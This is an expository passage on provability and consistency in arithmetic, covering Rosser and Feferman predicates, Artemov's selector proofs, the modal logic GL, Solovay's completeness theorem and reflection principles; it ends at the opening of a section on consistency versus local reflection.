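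This is possible because the theory is unsound. If PA is consistent, no natural number codes a proof of ⊥, so the axiom □⊥ is false in the natural numbers. Every model of PA + □⊥ is therefore nonstandard, and □⊥ holds in it only because of nonstandard elements, like the e that made □G true in the earlier example.

PA + □⊥ also shows why Saitou and Noguchi assume 1-consistency to conclude that T does not prove ¬Con(T). Consistency is enough to show that T does not prove Con(T), but a consistent T can still prove ¬Con(T).

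A consistent but unsound theory may refute an instance of its own reflection principle. Let ■ stand for provability in PA + □⊥. This theory proves ■⊥ and refutes ⊥, so it refutes ■⊥ → ⊥. It thereby proves that it has a false theorem. A sound theory leaves some instances of its reflection principle unproved, but it cannot refute any of them, because they are all true.

### Unprovable consistency and doubt

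An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. As *The Unprovability of Consistency* observes, a proof of Con(PA) in PA would therefore give us no reason to believe that PA is consistent, even if the second incompleteness theorem were false. So the theorem doesn't take away any reassurance that PA could otherwise have given us. Since the theorem is true, such a proof would show that PA is inconsistent.

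The theorem gives no reason to doubt that PA is consistent. "Unprovable" here means unprovable from PA's axioms, and other theories do prove Con(PA). The simplest is PA + Con(PA), where the proof is one line. Standard set theory (ZFC) gives a more informative proof. It defines the set of natural numbers and shows that PA's axioms all hold there and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so PA is sound and therefore consistent. Anyone who accepts that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers can reason the same way.

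These proofs will not persuade someone who seriously doubts PA, because ZFC assumes everything that PA does and much more. But PA's consistency can also be proved in a theory that does not contain PA. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen did this with a form of induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers, applied only to simple statements. His methods do not include PA's induction for arbitrary formulas. By the second incompleteness theorem, any proof of Con(PA) must use at least one principle that PA cannot prove.

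The theorem also depends on how one expresses consistency. Con(T) uses the standard provability predicate, but for some other predicates that are true of exactly the same theorems, T proves the corresponding consistency sentence.

### Hilbert's programme

The theorem matters more for what one theory can prove about another. In the 1920s, David Hilbert hoped to secure all of mathematics, including its reasoning about infinite sets, by using "finitary" methods to prove its consistency. These methods use only elementary reasoning about proofs as finite strings of symbols, so even someone who distrusts infinite sets could accept the result. Suppose that finitary methods fit into a theory weaker than ZFC, such as PA. ZFC proves everything that PA proves, once arithmetic is translated into the language of sets. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC), so PA does not prove it either. In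 1931, Gödel left open that some finitary proofs might not be expressible in the formal systems he had considered. The argument against Hilbert's programme requires that finitary methods fit into such a system, which most logicians now accept.

Gödel drew a broader conclusion in a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*. He said that the second theorem "makes the incompletability of mathematics particularly evident". Suppose someone claims to perceive with mathematical certainty that the axioms and rules of a definite system are all correct, and also believes that the system contains all of mathematics. According to Gödel, these claims contradict each other. Someone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and this is a mathematical insight that does not follow from the axioms.

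The argument shows that a person with this kind of certainty about a system as strong as ZFC knows a mathematical truth that the system cannot prove. Adding that truth as a new axiom does not complete the system, because the second incompleteness theorem also applies to the enlarged system. The argument does not establish that anyone has such certainty.

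## Which notions of proof and consistency escape the theorem

Löb's proof works for any predicate that satisfies necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation, so a predicate can escape the theorem only by violating at least one of these conditions. Some predicates do so even though, if PA is consistent, they are true of exactly the sentences that PA proves. PA can prove the consistency sentences formed with these predicates.

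### Rosser's predicate

Grobner gives a crude example in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026). Let □\*P mean that P is provable and is not the sentence 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the extra clause excludes no provable sentence, because 0 = 1 has no proof. PA immediately proves ¬□\*⊥ by definition, taking ⊥ to be 0 = 1.

Distribution fails for □\*. Let P be the theorem 1 + 1 = 2, and suppose PA proved □\*(P → ⊥) → (□\*P → □\*⊥). PA proves □\*P and refutes □\*⊥, so it would prove that P → ⊥ has no proof. But if PA is consistent, there is no sentence that it proves to be unprovable. Andrzej Mostowski used a similar predicate, which excludes the proofs of the contradiction. According to Kurahashi's *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019), Mostowski's predicate satisfies the other two conditions.

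J. Barkley Rosser introduced a subtler provability predicate in 1936 to strengthen the first incompleteness theorem. Gödel's proof had needed an assumption stronger than consistency to show that the theory does not refute G. Rosser's □ᴿP means that some number codes a proof of P and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬P. If PA is consistent, no theorem's negation has a proof, so □ᴿP is true exactly when P is a theorem.

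PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥ as follows. Some number n codes an actual proof of ¬⊥. If a number codes a proof of ⊥ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬⊥, it must be smaller than n. PA can verify case by case that none of these finitely many numbers codes a proof of ⊥. The same argument works for any sentence that PA refutes. PA therefore proves "if 1 + 2 = 5 is Rosser-provable, then 1 + 2 = 5" without proving 1 + 2 = 5, so Löb's theorem fails for □ᴿ.

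So no Rosser predicate satisfies both distribution and internal necessitation. Which conditions fail depends on the exact formula for "y codes a proof of x". Guaspari and Solovay constructed Rosser predicates that violate both. Bernardi and Montagna, and independently Arai, found Rosser predicates that satisfy distribution, and Arai found others that satisfy internal necessitation. The proof formulas that Kurahashi considers all agree on every natural number, so they can differ only in nonstandard models of PA.

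Whether a theory can prove its own consistency also depends on how consistency is stated. The statement can be that 0 = 1 is not provable, or that no sentence is provable together with its negation. PA proves that the two are equivalent for the standard provability predicate. Kurahashi constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy Hilbert and Bernays's 1939 conditions. Those conditions prevent a consistent theory from proving the second version, but PA proves the first version for every Rosser predicate. If a predicate satisfies Löb's conditions, a consistent theory can prove neither version.

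Rosser's consistency sentence is true even of an inconsistent theory if a proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before the first proof of 0 = 1. Proving the sentence therefore gives no assurance that the theory is consistent.

### Feferman's description of the axioms

In 1960, Solomon Feferman kept the usual definition of proof but changed the description of the axioms. Under his description for PA, x is an axiom exactly when it is a usual axiom of PA and the axioms of PA with codes up to that of x are consistent. If PA is consistent, this picks out exactly the usual axioms.

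The new description covers an axiom of PA exactly when the axioms up to and including it, ordered by code, are consistent. Mostowski showed that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, so PA can prove of each actual axiom that it fits the description. PA can also prove that the theory with this description is consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many axioms, and if the one with the largest code fits the description, then all the axioms up to it are consistent.

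Necessitation and distribution still hold, so internal necessitation must fail. The usual argument for internal necessitation requires that a finite calculation can verify a proof. Under Feferman's description, verifying that a formula is an axiom requires a claim about all possible proofs from the axioms up to it. PA cannot prove that the old and new descriptions pick out the same axioms, because it would then prove Con(PA).

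### Willard's weak arithmetics

Dan Willard weakened the theory itself. His arithmetics use subtraction and division as basic operations and do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. He showed that such a theory can consistently include an axiom stating its own consistency.

Several of his results concern semantic tableaux, a proof format without modus ponens. Given tableau proofs of P → Q and P, the shortest tableau proof of Q may be enormously longer than both, so a theory that cannot prove that sufficiently large numbers exist cannot carry out the usual argument that provability distributes over implication. This is a serious limitation, because much of ordinary arithmetic assumes that products always exist.

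### Do the conditions capture provability?

Visser's *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (2026) notes that the formula x = x, like "x codes a sentence", satisfies the derivability conditions but has nothing to do with proof. With this predicate, □P is the sentence ⌜P⌝ = ⌜P⌝, which PA proves for every P, so all three conditions hold trivially. The corresponding "consistency sentence" is ⌜⊥⌝ ≠ ⌜⊥⌝. If PA is consistent, it does not prove this sentence, but only because the sentence is false.

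Logicians disagree about whether a predicate that expresses provability must satisfy the derivability conditions. Georg Kreisel argued that it must, because a formula can hardly mean "x is a theorem" in a theory that cannot prove such simple properties of theorems. The test case was Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which does not even prove that x + y = y + x.

In 1976, Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved that Q does not prove Con(Q), at least for one natural way of coding proofs. They agreed with Kreisel that the result had no philosophical interest and presented it as the solution to a technical problem.

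They proved their theorem for a stronger theory, PA⁻, which has the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order but no induction. PA⁻ cannot prove the consistency of a system with only two sentences, ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. The system's only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥ and its only rule is modus ponens. It does not prove ⊥, because the rule gives ⊥ only if ⊥ already occurs earlier in the proof.

But PA⁻ has a nonstandard model in which some element codes a "proof" of ⊥. The proof starts with infinitely many copies of ⊥ → ⊥ and ends with infinitely many copies of ⊥. There is no first ⊥, so each one follows by modus ponens from ⊥ → ⊥ and an earlier ⊥. Induction would exclude this, since it implies that any list containing ⊥ has a first ⊥. Q is weaker than PA⁻, and its own logic includes the tiny system, so Q cannot prove Con(Q) either.

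Visser rejects Kreisel's objection. Kreisel seems to have accepted that the same sentence expresses the consistency of Q when it occurs in a stronger theory, and Visser sees no reason why its meaning should change when we ask whether Q proves it. We don't say that a theorem of set theory changes its meaning when we ask whether it can be proved without the axiom of choice. Visser also speculates that Kreisel's strict view was a reaction to Henkin's problem, where Kreisel had required too little of a provability predicate.

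Pavel Pudlák later found another proof of the second incompleteness theorem for Q. Q can define an initial segment of its numbers that satisfies a stronger theory, in which Gödel's argument works. If Q proved that no number codes a proof of ⊥, this would also hold in the segment, which the second incompleteness theorem for the stronger theory rules out. According to Visser, Pudlák's method also shows that Löb's theorem holds for Q, while Bezboruah and Shepherdson's method does not. Internal necessitation may fail for theories as weak as Q, so the three conditions are sufficient for Löb's theorem but not necessary.

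### Consistency up to a bound

Con(PA) is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs. But if PA is consistent, it can prove for any particular n that no proof of ⊥ has n or fewer symbols, because there are only finitely many candidates. Checking them one by one gives a proof whose length grows exponentially with n. Pudlák showed in 1986 that much shorter proofs exist. Grobner reports that their length grows only polynomially with n, for both PA and ZF (standard set theory without the axiom of choice).

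Short proofs are possible because PA can define truth for formulas of limited complexity, though not for all formulas at once. A proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, so PA can define truth for them and prove by induction that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be one of the lines. A larger n requires a new truth definition, so these arguments do not combine into a proof of Con(PA).

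### Artemov's selector proofs

Sergei Artemov claims that PA can prove its own consistency if we understand consistency as a series of statements. He first presented the argument in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) gives a later version, which appeared in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in 2025.

Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of ⊥". Con(PA) is the single sentence ∀x C(x). Artemov argues that Hilbert instead treated consistency as the series C(0), C(1), C(2), and so on. To prove a series, according to Artemov, one needs a selector and a verifier. The selector is a computable function s that takes each n to a proof of C(n), and the verifier is a single proof in PA that s always succeeds:

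∀x (s(x) codes a proof of C(x)).

Artemov's selector takes a proof D and finds a truth definition that covers all the formulas in D. It then constructs a PA proof that every line of D is true and 0 = 1 is not, so D is not a proof of 0 = 1. PA proves that this construction always works.

PA thus proves that every C(x) is provable. To conclude that every C(x) is true, it would need to prove that □C(x) implies C(x) for all x at once, which it cannot do if it is consistent. But for each particular number n, PA does prove "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n codes a proof of P, PA proves P. Otherwise PA can show by calculation that n does not code such a proof. So a selector proof gives a proof of each C(n) separately.

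Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept selector proofs. For example, they say arithmetic proves that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. The usual proof shows how to calculate the product's coefficients for any given pair, then proves the resulting equation in arithmetic.

He also considers the theory built by adding Con(PA) to PA, then adding the consistency sentence of the new theory, and so on through all finite stages. Any proof in the final theory uses only finitely many of these axioms, so it is already a proof in some stage, and the next stage has that stage's consistency as an axiom. This gives a selector proof that the final theory is consistent, although the theory does not prove its own Con sentence.

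Selector proofs are too easy to find. Suppose a selector checks whether x codes a proof of ⊥. If it does not, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If it does, the selector extends the proof of ⊥ to a proof of C(x), since everything follows from ⊥. PA can verify that this always works. Artemov accepts that this proves the series, but not that it proves consistency, because in the second case the proof of C(x) would be a fake. We therefore have to judge both the informal argument behind a selector and its formal properties. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, replies that the usual view also needs an informal judgement that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's sentence does not.

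Grobner tries to make this requirement more precise. His selector must identify the finite set of axioms a proof uses, prove in the theory that this set is consistent, and derive that the proof does not end in ⊥. He shows that such selectors exist for ZF as well as PA. He distinguishes three levels of uniformity: a selector that produces proofs by any means, one that checks the axioms used, and a proof of Con(T) itself, which is the only one of the three that the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

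Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, determines how much selector proofs can establish, without taking sides on what consistency means. PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves

Con(PA) → Con(W).

If W is PA, this is a tautology. If W is PA + Con(PA), PA would have to prove that Con(PA) implies the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Then PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each pointed out this limit to Artemov in 2019.

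The results of Artemov and Grobner also apply to PA + □⊥, the theory from the previous section that proves its own inconsistency, so that theory has a selector proof of its own consistency. Artemov acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory. Someone who doubts PA gains little from his proof. They can already tell whether any particular D is a proof of 0 = 1 by checking it and reading the last line, and the selector only gives them more proofs in PA when they want assurance about all D at once.

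Artemov rejects Con(PA) mainly because its quantifier also covers nonstandard elements, which do not correspond to actual proofs. This is correct, but it applies to every sentence of PA that begins with "for all x", including Goldbach's conjecture. In his 2026 survey, he concludes that formal systems, including AI systems, face no logical barrier to verifying their own derivations. However, as Grobner notes, a selector proof does not give the theory the general principle □P → P, so the theory still cannot infer P from the fact that P is provable.

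### Truth in models instead of provability

Löb's proof uses only the derivability conditions, so □ need not refer to proofs. *On Some Generalizations of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Suzuki and Yokoyama, 2026) replaces "provable" with "true in all models of a certain kind".

A theory is consistent exactly when it has a model. If a theory T can prove this fact and has a model, then by the second incompleteness theorem it has a model in which "T has no model" is true. Suzuki and Yokoyama prove similar results for more restricted kinds of models.

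The setting is second-order arithmetic, which has variables for sets of numbers as well as for numbers. The base theory is ACA₀, which proves the same sentences about numbers as PA. An ω-model contains exactly the ordinary natural numbers, but it may lack some sets of numbers. A βₙ-model is an ω-model that also gives the correct truth value to statements with up to n alternating blocks of quantifiers over sets. A single set of numbers can code such a model, so statements about the model can be expressed in the theory. Let □P mean that P is true in every coded βₙ-model of T.

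The three conditions hold for the following reasons:

1. Necessitation: every βₙ-model satisfies the axioms of ACA₀, and therefore its theorems.
2. Distribution: if P → Q and P are true in a model, so is Q.
3. Internal necessitation: suppose P is true in every coded βₙ-model of T. Let M be one of these models, and let M′ be a set in M that satisfies, within M, the definition of a coded βₙ-model of T. M gives the correct truth value to enough statements that M′ really is such a model, so P is true in M′. It follows that □P is true in M. Since M was arbitrary, □□P holds.

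If T has a coded βₙ-model, then by the formalized version of the second incompleteness theorem, it has one in which "T has no coded βₙ-model" is true.

John Steel had already proved the result for ω-models using computability theory. Mummert and Simpson proved it for βₙ-models when a machine can list the axioms of T, and Lutz and Walsh extended it to more complex sets of axioms. Suzuki and Yokoyama's argument covers both Steel's result and that of Lutz and Walsh. It also applies to theories whose axioms no machine can list and whose proofs therefore no machine can check. All these models contain only ordinary numbers, so the result does not depend on the nonstandard proof codes that Artemov blames for the unprovability of Con(PA).

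## Calculating what a theory can say about its own proofs

The derivations about □ in the earlier sections mostly used the same few rules and did not depend on how PA codes formulas as numbers. The modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, consists of these rules. It covers only a small part of what PA can prove, but an algorithm can decide which formulas are its theorems, which is impossible for PA.

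### Axioms and rules

A formula of GL can contain letters p, q and so on, which stand for arbitrary sentences, as well as ⊥, the usual connectives and □. GL has three kinds of axioms:

- all propositional tautologies
- distribution: □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- Löb's axiom: □(□A → A) → □A

Its rules are modus ponens and necessitation, which leads from a theorem A to □A.

To read a formula as a statement about PA, we replace each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and interpret □ as provability in PA. Logicians call such a replacement a realization. PA proves every realization of the axioms, since Löb's axiom becomes the formalized version of Löb's theorem. Both rules also hold for PA, so PA proves every realization of every theorem of GL.

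Internal necessitation, □P → □□P, is missing from the list because it follows from Löb's axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines the derivation, which applies the axiom to the formula P ∧ □P, called B here.

1. B implies P, so necessitation and distribution give □B → □P.
2. Assume P. If □B holds, then so does □P by step 1, and P and □P together are B. Hence P → (□B → B).
3. Necessitation and distribution turn this into □P → □(□B → B).
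4. Löb's axiom gives □(□B → B) → □B.
5. B implies □P, so □B → □□P.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 together give □P → □□P, which is internal necessitation. This derivation can't replace a separate proof of it for PA, because the proof that PA satisfies Löb's axiom already used internal necessitation.

Adding □A → A to GL as an axiom would make GL inconsistent. With A = ⊥, the axiom is □⊥ → ⊥. Necessitation would then give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and the new axiom would give ⊥. Logics of knowledge usually do have this axiom, because what someone knows must be true.

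### Trees of worlds

Finding derivations in GL by hand is tedious, and working with models is often easier. A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation "later than" between them, and a truth value for each letter at each world. "Later" here has nothing to do with time. The connectives work as usual within each world, and □A is true at a world exactly when A is true at every later world. At an end world, which has no later worlds, □A is therefore true for every A, including ⊥.

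Löb's axiom holds at every world, for every assignment of truth values to the letters, exactly when the relation meets two conditions. It must be transitive, so that if world B is later than world A, and world C is later than B, then C is later than A. It must also have no infinite ascending path, which is an endless sequence of worlds, each later than the one before. No world can therefore be later than itself, because repeating that world forever would form such a path.

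To see that these conditions are sufficient, suppose that □(□P → P) is true at a world w but □P is false there. Then P fails at some world later than w. Among the worlds later than w where P fails, choose a world v that has none of these worlds later than it. Such a v exists, because otherwise we could keep moving to later worlds where P fails and obtain an infinite path. By transitivity, all worlds later than v are also later than w, so P holds at all of them and □P is true at v. Since v is later than w, □P → P is also true at v. So P is true at v, which contradicts the choice of v.

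The conditions are also necessary:

- If there is an infinite path, let P be false at the worlds on the path and true everywhere else. At each world on the path, the next one makes □P false, so □P → P is true. Elsewhere P is true, so □P → P is true there too. At the start of the path, □(□P → P) is therefore true and □P is false.
- If the relation is not transitive, there are worlds w, v and u such that v is later than w and u is later than v, but u is not later than w. Let P be false only at v and u. Then □P → P is true at v, because u makes □P false there, and it is true at all other worlds later than w, because P is. So □(□P → P) is true at w, but □P is false.

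In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL is complete for these models, without knowing that the logic had anything to do with arithmetic. If GL does not prove A, then A is false at the root of some finite tree, which is a model with one first world (the root) and branches that never rejoin.

Completeness does not extend to infinite sets of formulas. For example, one such set requires that some later world satisfies p₀, that every later world satisfying p₀ has a later world satisfying p₁, that every later world satisfying p₁ has one satisfying p₂, and so on. Every finite part of this set has a model, but the whole set has none, because it would need an infinite path. No contradiction follows from the set in GL, however, because any derivation uses only finitely many of its formulas.

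### The chain for falsehood

Take three worlds a, b and c, where b is later than a, and c is later than both. No letters are needed to tell them apart:

| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | □□□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | false | false | true |
| b | false | true | true |
| c | true | true | true |

At the end world c, □⊥ is true because there is no later world. It is false at a and b because ⊥ is false at c. The sentence □□⊥ is true at b because □⊥ is true at c, the only later world, but it is false at a because □⊥ is false at b. The sentence □□□⊥ is true everywhere.

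As statements about PA, □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, □□⊥ that PA proves its own inconsistency, and □□□⊥ that PA proves that it proves its own inconsistency. At b, PA is consistent but proves that it is not. If PA is sound, all three statements are false, so none of the three worlds describes the actual situation, though PA cannot rule out the possibilities they describe.

The implication □□⊥ → □⊥ is false at b. It means that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. This is true if PA is sound, but PA cannot prove it. The implication is □P → P with P = □⊥, so if PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove the false statement □⊥.

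The negations of these sentences express increasingly strong forms of consistency. ¬□⊥ is Con(PA), ¬□□⊥ is equivalent to the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and each further box strengthens the statement in the same way. *The Logic of Provability* (Japaridze and de Jongh, 1998) classifies theories by how many of the corresponding statements are true of them. A theory has height n if the first n are true and the rest are false. An inconsistent theory has height 0. If PA is sound, it has infinite height, while PA + □⊥, which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, has height 1.

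Many other sentences reduce to members of this chain. The rank of a world is the number of steps in the longest path from it to an end world, so c has rank 0, b has rank 1 and a has rank 2. The sentence □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front, is true exactly at the worlds of rank less than n.

Let A be any formula without letters. Its truth value at a world depends only on the world's rank. A world of rank m has later worlds of every lower rank and no others, so □A is true at rank m exactly when A is true at all lower ranks. If A is true at every rank, so is □A. Otherwise, let k be the lowest rank where A is false. Then □A is true exactly at ranks 0 to k, which makes it equivalent to □ᵏ⁺¹⊥. Replacing boxed formulas this way, from the inside out, turns every formula without letters into one built from the sentences □ⁿ⊥ using only connectives.

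For example, ¬□⊥ is false at rank 0, so □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥. Negating both sides gives the earlier equivalence Con(PA) ↔ ¬□Con(PA).

This makes it easy to calculate which letterless sentences are true and which are provable. If PA is sound, every □ⁿ⊥ is false, so a letterless sentence is true exactly when it holds at all sufficiently high ranks. It is provable exactly when it holds at every rank. Suppose PA proves A although A is false at rank k. Then A implies □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵏ⊥, which fails only at rank k. PA therefore proves □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ → □ᵏ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves □ᵏ⊥, which is false.

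### The fixed point theorem

The diagonal lemma produces sentences that refer to themselves, such as Gödel's G. The fixed point theorem of Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin shows that many of these sentences are equivalent to ones without self-reference. The encyclopedia dates their independent proofs to 1975, while *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) dates de Jongh's unpublished proofs to 1974.

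**Fixed point theorem.** If every occurrence of p in A(p) is inside a box, then there is a formula B, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent in GL.

If p is the only letter, we can find B by computing the truth value of p rank by rank, as Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* explains. At rank 0 every boxed formula is true, which determines the truth value of A(p) and therefore of p. That value then determines the truth values of the boxed formulas at rank 1, and so on.

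| Sentence | Equation | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am unprovable" | p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| "I am provable" | p ↔ □p | true | true | true | ¬⊥ |
| "My negation is provable" | p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ |

The results for "I am unprovable" and "I am provable" match what we already know about Gödel's and Henkin's sentences. "My negation is provable" is equivalent to the negation of Gödel's sentence G, since ¬G is equivalent to □G.

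Ranks are not enough for "If I am provable, then q", or p ↔ (□p → q), because q can have different truth values at worlds of the same rank. Arbital describes another method. First replace the boxed part □p with a truth, which turns □p → q into q. Then put this result in place of p inside the box, which gives

□q → q.

This is a fixed point if □q → q is equivalent to □(□q → q) → q. Löb's axiom gives □(□q → q) → □q, and the converse holds because q implies □q → q. So □(□q → q) is equivalent to □q, which makes the two formulas equivalent. If A(p) has several boxed parts, we treat each part as true in turn, solve the simpler equation that remains, and insert the solution into that part.

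The sentence L in Löb's proof satisfies this equation with P in place of q, so L is equivalent to □P → P, the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. The proof uses self-reference, but once we have the theorem, we can express L without self-reference.

The same method applies to "q does not provably imply this sentence", or p ↔ ¬□(q → p). Replacing □(q → p) with ⊤ makes the right side ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for p in the original right side then gives ¬□(q → ⊥), which is equivalent to ¬□¬q. So the sentence is equivalent to "PA does not refute q".

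The requirement that p occur only inside boxes excludes the liar equation p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution, and p ↔ p, which every sentence solves. To evaluate a boxed formula at a world, we need the truth value of p only at later worlds, where we have already calculated it.

Löb's axiom and the fixed points depend on each other. *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) notes that the existence of these fixed points implies Löb's axiom, by Löb's own argument. Japaridze and de Jongh see a negative side to the theorem, which is that self-reference using only □ and connectives gives no sentences with essentially new properties, apart from its initial use in the proofs of Gödel and Löb. This is one reason logicians often use Rosser's method of comparing proofs when they want unusual self-referential sentences.

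### Solovay's completeness theorem

Every theorem of GL holds for PA, and Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL includes every general law of provability in PA.

**Solovay's theorem.** GL proves A if and only if PA proves every realization of A.

For the harder direction, Solovay starts with a formula A that GL does not prove and constructs a realization of A that PA does not prove. By modal completeness, A is false at the root r of some finite tree. Solovay adds a new world 0 before the root and defines a function h that starts at 0 and moves through the tree as it checks the natural numbers in order. If h is at world w and reaches a number that codes a PA proof of "h does not end up at v", for some v later than w, then h moves to v. Otherwise it stays at w. This rule refers to the final position of h, so defining h requires a self-referential construction similar to the diagonal lemma.

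Let E_w be the sentence "h ends up at w". Since h moves only to later worlds and the tree is finite, h must stop somewhere, and PA proves this. If PA is sound, h never leaves 0. If it did, it would end up at some other world w, but h moves to w only when PA proves that it does not end up there, so PA would have proved a false statement. It follows that PA cannot refute E_w for any w in the original tree, because such a proof would make h leave 0.

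Now suppose, inside PA, that h ends up at some w other than 0. Then two things follow:

1. PA proves that h ends up at a world later than w. The move to w happened because of a proof of ¬E_w. PA can also verify by calculation that h reaches w, and from there h can go only to later worlds.
2. PA does not refute E_v for any v later than w, because a proof of ¬E_v would make h leave w.

Under the assumption E_w, provability therefore behaves like truth at every world later than w, just as □ does in the tree. Solovay replaces each letter p with the arithmetic sentence "h ends up at a world where p is true". With this realization, PA + E_w proves the formulas true at w and refutes those false there. In particular, PA + E_r refutes the realization of A. Since PA + E_r is consistent, PA does not prove that realization.

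The theorem turns small trees into results about unprovability. In a tree with a root and two end worlds, where p is true at one end world and false at the other, □p ∨ □¬p is false at the root. There is therefore an arithmetic sentence S for which PA does not prove □S ∨ □¬S. PA neither proves nor refutes S, since a proof of either S or ¬S would give a proof of the disjunction. A later, uniform version of the theorem provides a single sequence of arithmetic sentences for all modal formulas. If PA proves a formula with these sentences in place of its letters, then GL proves the formula.

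Solovay also determined which formulas are true under every realization, whether or not PA proves them. They are the theorems of a logic called S, whose axioms are the theorems of GL and all instances of □A → A, and whose only rule is modus ponens. S cannot include necessitation, because applying it to □⊥ → ⊥ would lead to a contradiction, as above. S contains ¬□⊥, which is true but not provable in GL or PA.

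Solovay's method of embedding a tree in arithmetic remains the standard one, but there are alternatives. Pakhomov (2017), in *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points*, constructed the required sentences without self-referential definitions. Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026), in *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, kept Solovay's construction but obtained the tree by treating the search for a proof of A as a game, in which a verifier tries to find a proof and a refuter tries to prevent this. If A has no proof, the refuter has a winning strategy, and this strategy forms the finite tree that they embed in arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi checked Solovay's theorem in Lean.

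### Deciding which formulas are theorems

To decide whether A is a theorem of GL, an algorithm can search for a finite tree where A is false. The length of A limits how deep the tree needs to be, so the search always ends. The search needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of A, so the problem is in the complexity class PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most complexity theorists expect such problems to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

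Pakhomov (2013) notes in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that formulas with only one letter are already as hard to decide as the general case. Formulas without letters can be decided in polynomial time, so the rank method stays practical for long ones, including those that describe agents acting on proofs about one another.

### What GL leaves out

Most theories have the same provability logic, GL. Solovay's theorem holds for ZFC as well as PA, assuming that ZFC is 1-consistent. It also holds for much weaker theories that have the exponential function and induction for simple formulas. For some theories with still weaker arithmetic, the encyclopedia lists the provability logic as an open question. According to a theorem of Albert Visser, included in Japaridze and de Jongh's survey, the provability logic of a theory that contains PA depends only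 on the theory's height. If the height is infinite, the logic is GL. If the height is n, the logic consists of the formulas that follow from □ⁿ⊥ in GL.

The box also expresses nothing about a proof except that it exists, so GL cannot state that a proof is short or that one proof comes before another. Rosser's predicate depends on that order.

GL has no quantifiers either, so it cannot express the difference between "for each number x, PA proves C(x)" and "PA proves that C(x) holds for every x". If C(x) means that x does not code a proof of ⊥, Artemov's selector establishes the first, but the second holds only if PA is inconsistent. Adding quantifiers loses most of what makes GL useful. *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019) credits Franco Montagna with showing that the obvious quantified version of GL has no fixed point theorem and is not complete for PA. Valery Vardanyan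 proved in 1986 that no algorithm can list all the quantified laws of provability, so no set of axioms that an algorithm can list yields exactly these laws.

Intuitionistic arithmetic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false, obeys laws of provability that PA does not. One, due to Daniel Leivant, is □(A ∨ B) → □(A ∨ □B). Japaridze and de Jongh wrote in 1998 that nobody knew the theory's full provability logic. *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) presents a completeness proof for a candidate called iGLH.

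Finally, GL has only one box and so describes one theory at a time. To study a theory that reasons about another, we need two boxes, and the laws that connect them depend on the two theories. In the logic ER, for example, one axiom is

□₁(□₀A → A),

which means that the second theory proves every instance of the first theory's reflection principle, as ZFC does for PA. Becker and Sierra Miranda explain why the tree models no longer work. For the axiom to hold in a model regardless of truth values, every world that □₁ reaches would have to be later than itself in the ordering for □₀. Löb's axiom for □₀ forbids this, so □₁ could not reach any world at all, and □₁⊥ would be true everywhere. But ER does not prove □₁⊥, the claim that the second theory is inconsistent. Tim Carlson therefore used models that satisfy only some instances of the axiom, and proved that ER is nevertheless complete for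 its interpretation in arithmetic.

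## Adding trust in a theory as a new axiom

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it already proves. Someone who accepts PA will usually accept all of these implications, and can add them to PA as new axioms. For a theory T, with □ standing for provability in T, there are three natural things to add:

- the consistency sentence Con(T)
- local reflection: □P → P, for every sentence P
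- uniform reflection: ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), for every formula φ(x) with a free number variable

Here □φ(x) means that T proves the sentence formed by putting the numeral for x into φ. Uniform reflection implies local reflection, because φ need not contain x. Local reflection implies Con(T), because its instance for P = ⊥ is equivalent to Con(T).

If T is sound, all these axioms are true, and adding them gives another sound theory. Consistency alone is not enough. For example, PA + □⊥ refutes its own consistency sentence, so adding that sentence produces a contradiction. The rest of this section assumes that PA is sound.

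### Consistency is weaker than local reflection

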